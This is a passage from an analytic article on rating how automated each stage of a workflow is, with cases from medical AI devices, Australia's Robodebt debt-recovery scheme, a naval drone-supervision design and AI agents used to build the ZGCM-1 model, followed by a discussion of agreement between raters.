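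Failures also differ between experiments and divided workflows. An experimenter can switch off an aid and tell participants to continue by hand. In a divided workflow, one agent's failure often reaches the next as ordinary input. If the AI agent files a photograph of the wrong kitchen, the damage model may correctly price the damage it shows, and neither the model nor the payment system will have broken down. Recovery then depends on whether someone later in the workflow notices that the photograph does not belong to the claim. Experiments that measure how quickly people resume manual control do not test this ability.

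A better experiment for the insurer would vary both the stage of automation and the person's contact with the case. Some adjusters would follow each test claim from the customer's first report, while others would receive the finished file. For half the claims in each group, the software would supply only an estimate of the damage. For the other half, it would also recommend an outcome. The researchers would plant the same mistakes early in the files and count how many the adjusters corrected. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

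| Adjuster's contact with the claim | Mistakes corrected with an estimate only | Mistakes corrected with a recommendation too | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first report | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only at the handoff | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Here a recommendation adds less harm at the handoff only because adjusters there already miss most of the mistakes. The other two columns show that an insurer would gain more by improving what those adjusters know about the case, although the last column alone might suggest that recommendations are safer for people who know little about it. The pattern could also be reversed, since someone without independent knowledge of a claim may be more inclined to accept advice. Experiments in which one operator follows the whole task cannot show which pattern is right.

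## Real workflows rated stage by stage

The insurer's workflow is easy to rate because its details are invented. Raters of a real workflow have to rely on product documents, official inquiries or the opinions of the people involved. Four documented cases, from medicine, public benefits, naval surveillance and AI development, differ widely in what the raters knew.

### Medical devices and the hospitals that use them

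In 2021 a team of health informatics researchers sorted medical devices that use machine learning by the four stages. They looked for devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by February 2020 and that help clinicians make decisions. They found 137 candidates, 49 of which met their criteria, and gave each one the label of the latest stage it automates:

| Latest stage automated | Devices | Example |
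|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4 | Software that makes brain scans sharper |
| Information analysis | 14 | Software that measures the volume of parts of the brain |
| Decision selection | 29 | Software that reports whether a patient has an abnormal heart rhythm |
| Action implementation | 2 | Software that captures an ultrasound image once the quality is good enough |

They also sorted the devices by autonomy. They classed 23 as assistive, meaning the clinician still makes the decision and often has to confirm what the device found. Another 12 supply information that clinicians can use in their own decisions. The remaining 14 provide a decision that someone can act on, most of them by flagging scans that a specialist should read urgently.

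The figure of 29 depends on the researchers' choice of reference task. They used the clinical task, usually a diagnosis, so they counted software that reports an abnormal heart rhythm as selecting a decision. If the reference task were treating the patient, the same report would count as analysis, because a doctor would still have to choose a treatment. Only one of the 49 devices recommended changes to treatment, but a patient who read that most medical AI "automates decision selection" could easily think that most of it chooses treatments.

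The label is also not a full profile. It gives one stage per device and does not show who performs the others.

The researchers used the approval documents as evidence, which describe how manufacturers intend clinicians to use each device. Most of the approvals went through a route for products substantially equivalent to ones already on the market, and these approvals contain less detail than those for new types of device. Almost a third did not mention machine learning.

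The number of devices has since grown greatly. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how people talk about AI in medicine, cites a review of 903 AI devices approved by August 2024. The review examined the clinical evidence for the devices but did not sort them by stage. It found that 24% had no clinical performance study and another 44% had studies that were not publicly reported. Only 8% of the investigations were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data. The 2021 count is still a useful example of how to classify devices, but it is too old to describe what hospitals now buy.

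Even a current count would not be enough to rate a hospital's workflow. Suppose two hospitals buy the same software for flagging possible strokes, and a radiologist reads every scan at both. At the first hospital, radiologists read each scan within ten minutes, so the order in which they read them hardly matters. At the second, scans wait up to three hours, and the software largely determines which patients wait longest. The software has the same label at both hospitals, but it makes an important decision about patients' care only at the second.

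European law has a similar gap. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that whether software legally "informs" or "drives" a clinical decision depends on its intended purpose, while its practical influence depends on how people behave. A manufacturer can write "the clinician retains responsibility" in the instructions without knowing whether clinicians at a particular hospital have time to look at the original scan. The instruction also adds the task of checking the device's output to the clinician's work, and a label for the device does not include that task.

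### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of social security benefits. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the software as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. The software was therefore not AI in the current sense.

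That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), published its findings in three volumes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview, which has enough detail for a reader to follow a case from beginning to end. The reference task is to decide whether one person was overpaid and to recover any debt.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Department of Human Services began by sending the Australian Taxation Office a file of people who had received benefits. The tax office matched them with the income their employers had reported and sent the matched records back. The department's system compared the reported income with what each person had declared. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain.

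If the person did not reply or did not explain the difference, the system averaged the income by dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which could be a whole financial year. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights as $500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system will conclude that she was overpaid by

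13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $300) = $1,300.

With the 10% penalty that the department could add, the debt comes to $1,430. She owes nothing.

The system then raised the debt and the department began collecting it. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, passages selected by the lobby group Self Employed Australia, people still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department automatically withheld part of their payments. The department also ordered banks and the tax office to take money from people's savings or tax refunds, and its systems generated the vast majority of these orders automatically.

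Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated each case. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, describe the procedure in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. The officer asked the person for payslips and, if these were missing, generally wrote to the employer. Officers could average annual income only after trying every other way to find out what the person had earned.

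The Commission's overview does not use the four-stage model. **The stages and levels in this table are the writer's own ratings**, based on these accounts of the online system that the department introduced in 2016:

| Stage | Who or what performed it | Human checking removed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Systems at the department and tax office matched records; the person supplied payslips | Officers' requests to people and employers for pay records | High for matching, low for payslips |
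| Information analysis | The department's system averaged the income and calculated the overpayment | Officers' work to establish fortnightly earnings | High |
| Decision selection | The department's system raised the debt | Officers' judgement of whether a debt existed | 6 or 7 on the ten-level scale |
| Action implementation | The department's system sent notices and withheld payments; debt collectors pursued some people | Review of the debt before the notice went out | High, except for the debt collectors |

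The decision level depends on whether the first letter arrived. Someone who received it had a limited time to object before the system went ahead, which is level 6. But the department used the addresses in its records, and many people had moved in the years since they stopped receiving benefits. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. For them the decision was at level 7 or higher.

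Level 6 also makes the scheme sound fairer than it was. On the ten-level scale, the person who can object is normally an operator with some knowledge of the system. In this scheme, that person was a member of the public who might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. The department had also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

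Department staff had little chance to correct the results. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that staff played no meaningful part when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. One employee alleged that the department did not let officers check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

Without officers, the department could handle far more cases. It went from investigating about 20,000 a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected to average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

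In 2019 the department stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared that such averages could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Some people went without food, and the Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

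The profile helps to explain how one bad rule reached so many people, but it does not show that the rule was bad. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled cases manually, and it still raised debts from the tax data when people did not respond. That version would have rated lower on automation but could have produced the same false debt for the woman in the example. Restoring a human decision would have helped only if the officer had been free to look for better evidence.

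The profile also leaves out a problem at the handoff between the two agencies, which could each process their records correctly and still contribute to a false debt. An employer's annual figure is suitable for working out a year's tax, but it does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A tax official told the Commission that the tax office had taken no specific steps to ensure that every use of its data complied with social security law.

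### A naval design that mixes levels

In the third case, Van Tuijn and colleagues designed ways for a naval operator to supervise a fleet of uncrewed surveillance boats, a system that does not yet exist. They assigned the levels themselves, using their own version of NASA's eight-level scale, so they did not have to infer how the system was supposed to work.

The first two interfaces each used the same level of automation at every stage. At level 4, the software proposes tasks for the boats and the operator chooses among them. At level 6, the operator sets goals, and the software chooses and starts the tasks. Two experts in naval operations judged these interfaces in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear overall preference because each design had strengths in different situations.

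The team then combined the two levels:

| Stage | Mixed design |
|---|---|
| Observe | Level 6: the software gathers, filters and prioritizes data, and the operator can ask for the details |
| Orient | Level 6: the software interprets the data and gives its reasons; the operator can also see unfiltered data, as at level 4 |
| Decide | Level 4: the software ranks possible actions, and the operator can replace them with others |
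| Act | Level 4 for safety-critical actions; level 6 for routine ones, such as keeping the boats out of one another's way |

Two more experts judged an interface for this design. According to the paper's abstract, the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed designs best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. In the conclusion, however, the team writes that it has not yet fully evaluated its claims about the mixed design.

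The caution is justified. Even if both of the later experts approved of the mixed design, and the team had picked them at random from all naval experts, the true share who would approve could plausibly be as low as 16%. The two pairs also judged different interfaces, so any difference in their opinions could have come from the people rather than the designs. Feedback from four experts can reveal a confusing button or missing information, but it can't show that operators would make fewer mistakes with the mixed design. The team also lists possible disadvantages, such as operators losing track of who is in control.

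The paper also describes the most important level in two ways. In the table for the mixed design, the software takes safety-critical actions only after a person approves them. In a second, more detailed table of the interaction, the software can take such an action after approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". On the ten-level scale, the first rule is level 5 and the second is level 6. If the operator is busy with another boat when the time runs out, the action goes ahead only under the second rule.

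### AI agents that help to build an AI model

*ZGCM-1* describes how AI agents were used throughout the development of its model. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' independence from 1 to 5 in each of 11 task categories, for a total of 99 ratings. At level 2 an agent carries out procedures that people specified. At level 3 it adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4 it plans and carries out work by itself within goals that people set.

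The team then agreed on a level for each category:

| Agreed level | Categories of task |
|---|---|
| 4 | Running and monitoring experiments; deployment |
| 3 | Cleaning data; acquiring data; generating synthetic data; designing operators (low-level computing routines); designing training and inference frameworks; managing computing resources; evaluating models |
| 2 | Designing the model's architecture; designing learning algorithms |

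The agreed levels range from 2 to 4, and the team concluded that a single level for the whole workflow would fit poorly. The individual ratings range from 1 to 5.

The level a team agrees on may not show how much its members disagreed. For acquiring data, six of the nine contributors chose level 4, two chose level 2 and one chose level 1. The team settled on level 3, which none of them had chosen. For evaluating models, it also settled on level 3, although seven of the nine had chosen level 4.

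The second result may have come from a category that was too broad. The team's main set of tests runs without human help, which fits level 4. But building those tests required experts to settle disagreements and approve substantial changes, which is closer to level 3. A contributor who mostly ran the tests could reasonably give a higher rating than one who built them.

These ratings apply to whole tasks, not to individual stages. "Cleaning data: level 3" covers finding low-quality samples, working out what is wrong with them, choosing what to remove and running the program that removes it. An agent at this level asks for approval before important changes, so its decision stage might be at level 5 on the ten-level scale while it performs the other three stages almost alone. A four-stage profile would require making each of the 11 categories a separate reference task and rating it again.

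The contributors were also rating a way of working they had helped create. They knew it better than an outsider could, but their ratings are opinions, not counts of how often a person had to step in. The team makes the same point and warns that small differences between average ratings mean little.

### What raters need to know

In two of the cases, the decision level depends on what happens when nobody responds. Robodebt raised the debt. The naval design waits according to one description and proceeds according to another. What happens without a response is often the most useful fact for a rater to establish, because a procedure that "gives people an opportunity to respond" could be at level 5 or level 6.

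Raters also need to know how often people respond. The Robodebt rule gave everyone a chance to correct the tax data, but only 40% responded in the pilots, so most people would probably not use it. For medical devices, the equivalent would be how often clinicians look at the original scan before accepting a result. Approval documents don't give that figure because they describe the intended use.

Organizations usually publish what a system is for and who is formally responsible for it. They are much less likely to publish the rules in the software, the share of cases that take each route, or how often staff overrule the results. Some of these facts would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat, and others would embarrass the organization.

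Robodebt shows how much can depend on what the organization discloses. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office investigated the scheme and concluded that the method of calculating debts had not changed and that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Meers and colleagues recognized that the information going into the calculation was different, but still treated this mainly as a problem of communication and usability. The Commission later found that two departments had concealed important information from the Ombudsman, including legal advice.

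The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had much stronger powers. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses. Few workflows will receive that much scrutiny. The Commission therefore recommended that departments tell the public when they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works and make the rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. If departments followed this advice, an outsider could rate the analysis and decision stages without a royal commission, but would still need figures on how people used the system.

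### Would two raters agree?

Researchers set out to measure agreement between raters in only one of the four cases, the medical device study. Two of them rated every device separately and then settled their differences. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the devices rather than from the raters. It was 0.97 for autonomy and 0.70 for stage, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.82 for stage.

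Surprisingly, the two researchers found it harder to agree on the stage than on the level of autonomy. One likely reason is that many approvals explicitly leave the final decision to the clinician, which nearly settles the autonomy rating. It takes more judgement to decide whether marking an area on an X-ray counts as analysis or as a decision, and an analyst who used the costs-and-values test could disagree with both researchers.

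The *ZGCM-1* team did not publish a measure of agreement, but its 99 ratings are enough to calculate one. Two contributors picked at random gave the same task the same level 52.5% of the time. If everyone had handed out the same mix of levels without regard to the task, they would have matched 30.9% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.525 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309) ≈ 0.31.

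A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure is strict because it treats a difference of one level the same as a difference of three. Only about 12% of pairs were two or more levels apart. Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people. One contributor gave the highest rating, alone or tied, for all 11 tasks.

This result is not directly comparable with the one for medical devices. The measures differ, and the device raters worked from the same documents, while the nine contributors were more likely to draw on different experiences of the agents.

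Two people rating Robodebt from the Commission's report would probably agree that analysis was highly automated. They might disagree about acquisition, because one could emphasize the automatic matching and the other the search for payslips. They might also disagree about whether to rate the decision for people who received the letter or for those who did not. If each rater writes down the fact behind a level, such as "raises the debt if there is no reply", they can at least tell whether they disagree about the facts or the scale.

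However, two people who read the same approval document may give a device identical ratings and still both be wrong about how a hospital uses it. A better test would be to have one rater read the documents and the other study the hospital's logs and spend a week with its radiologists, and then compare their profiles.
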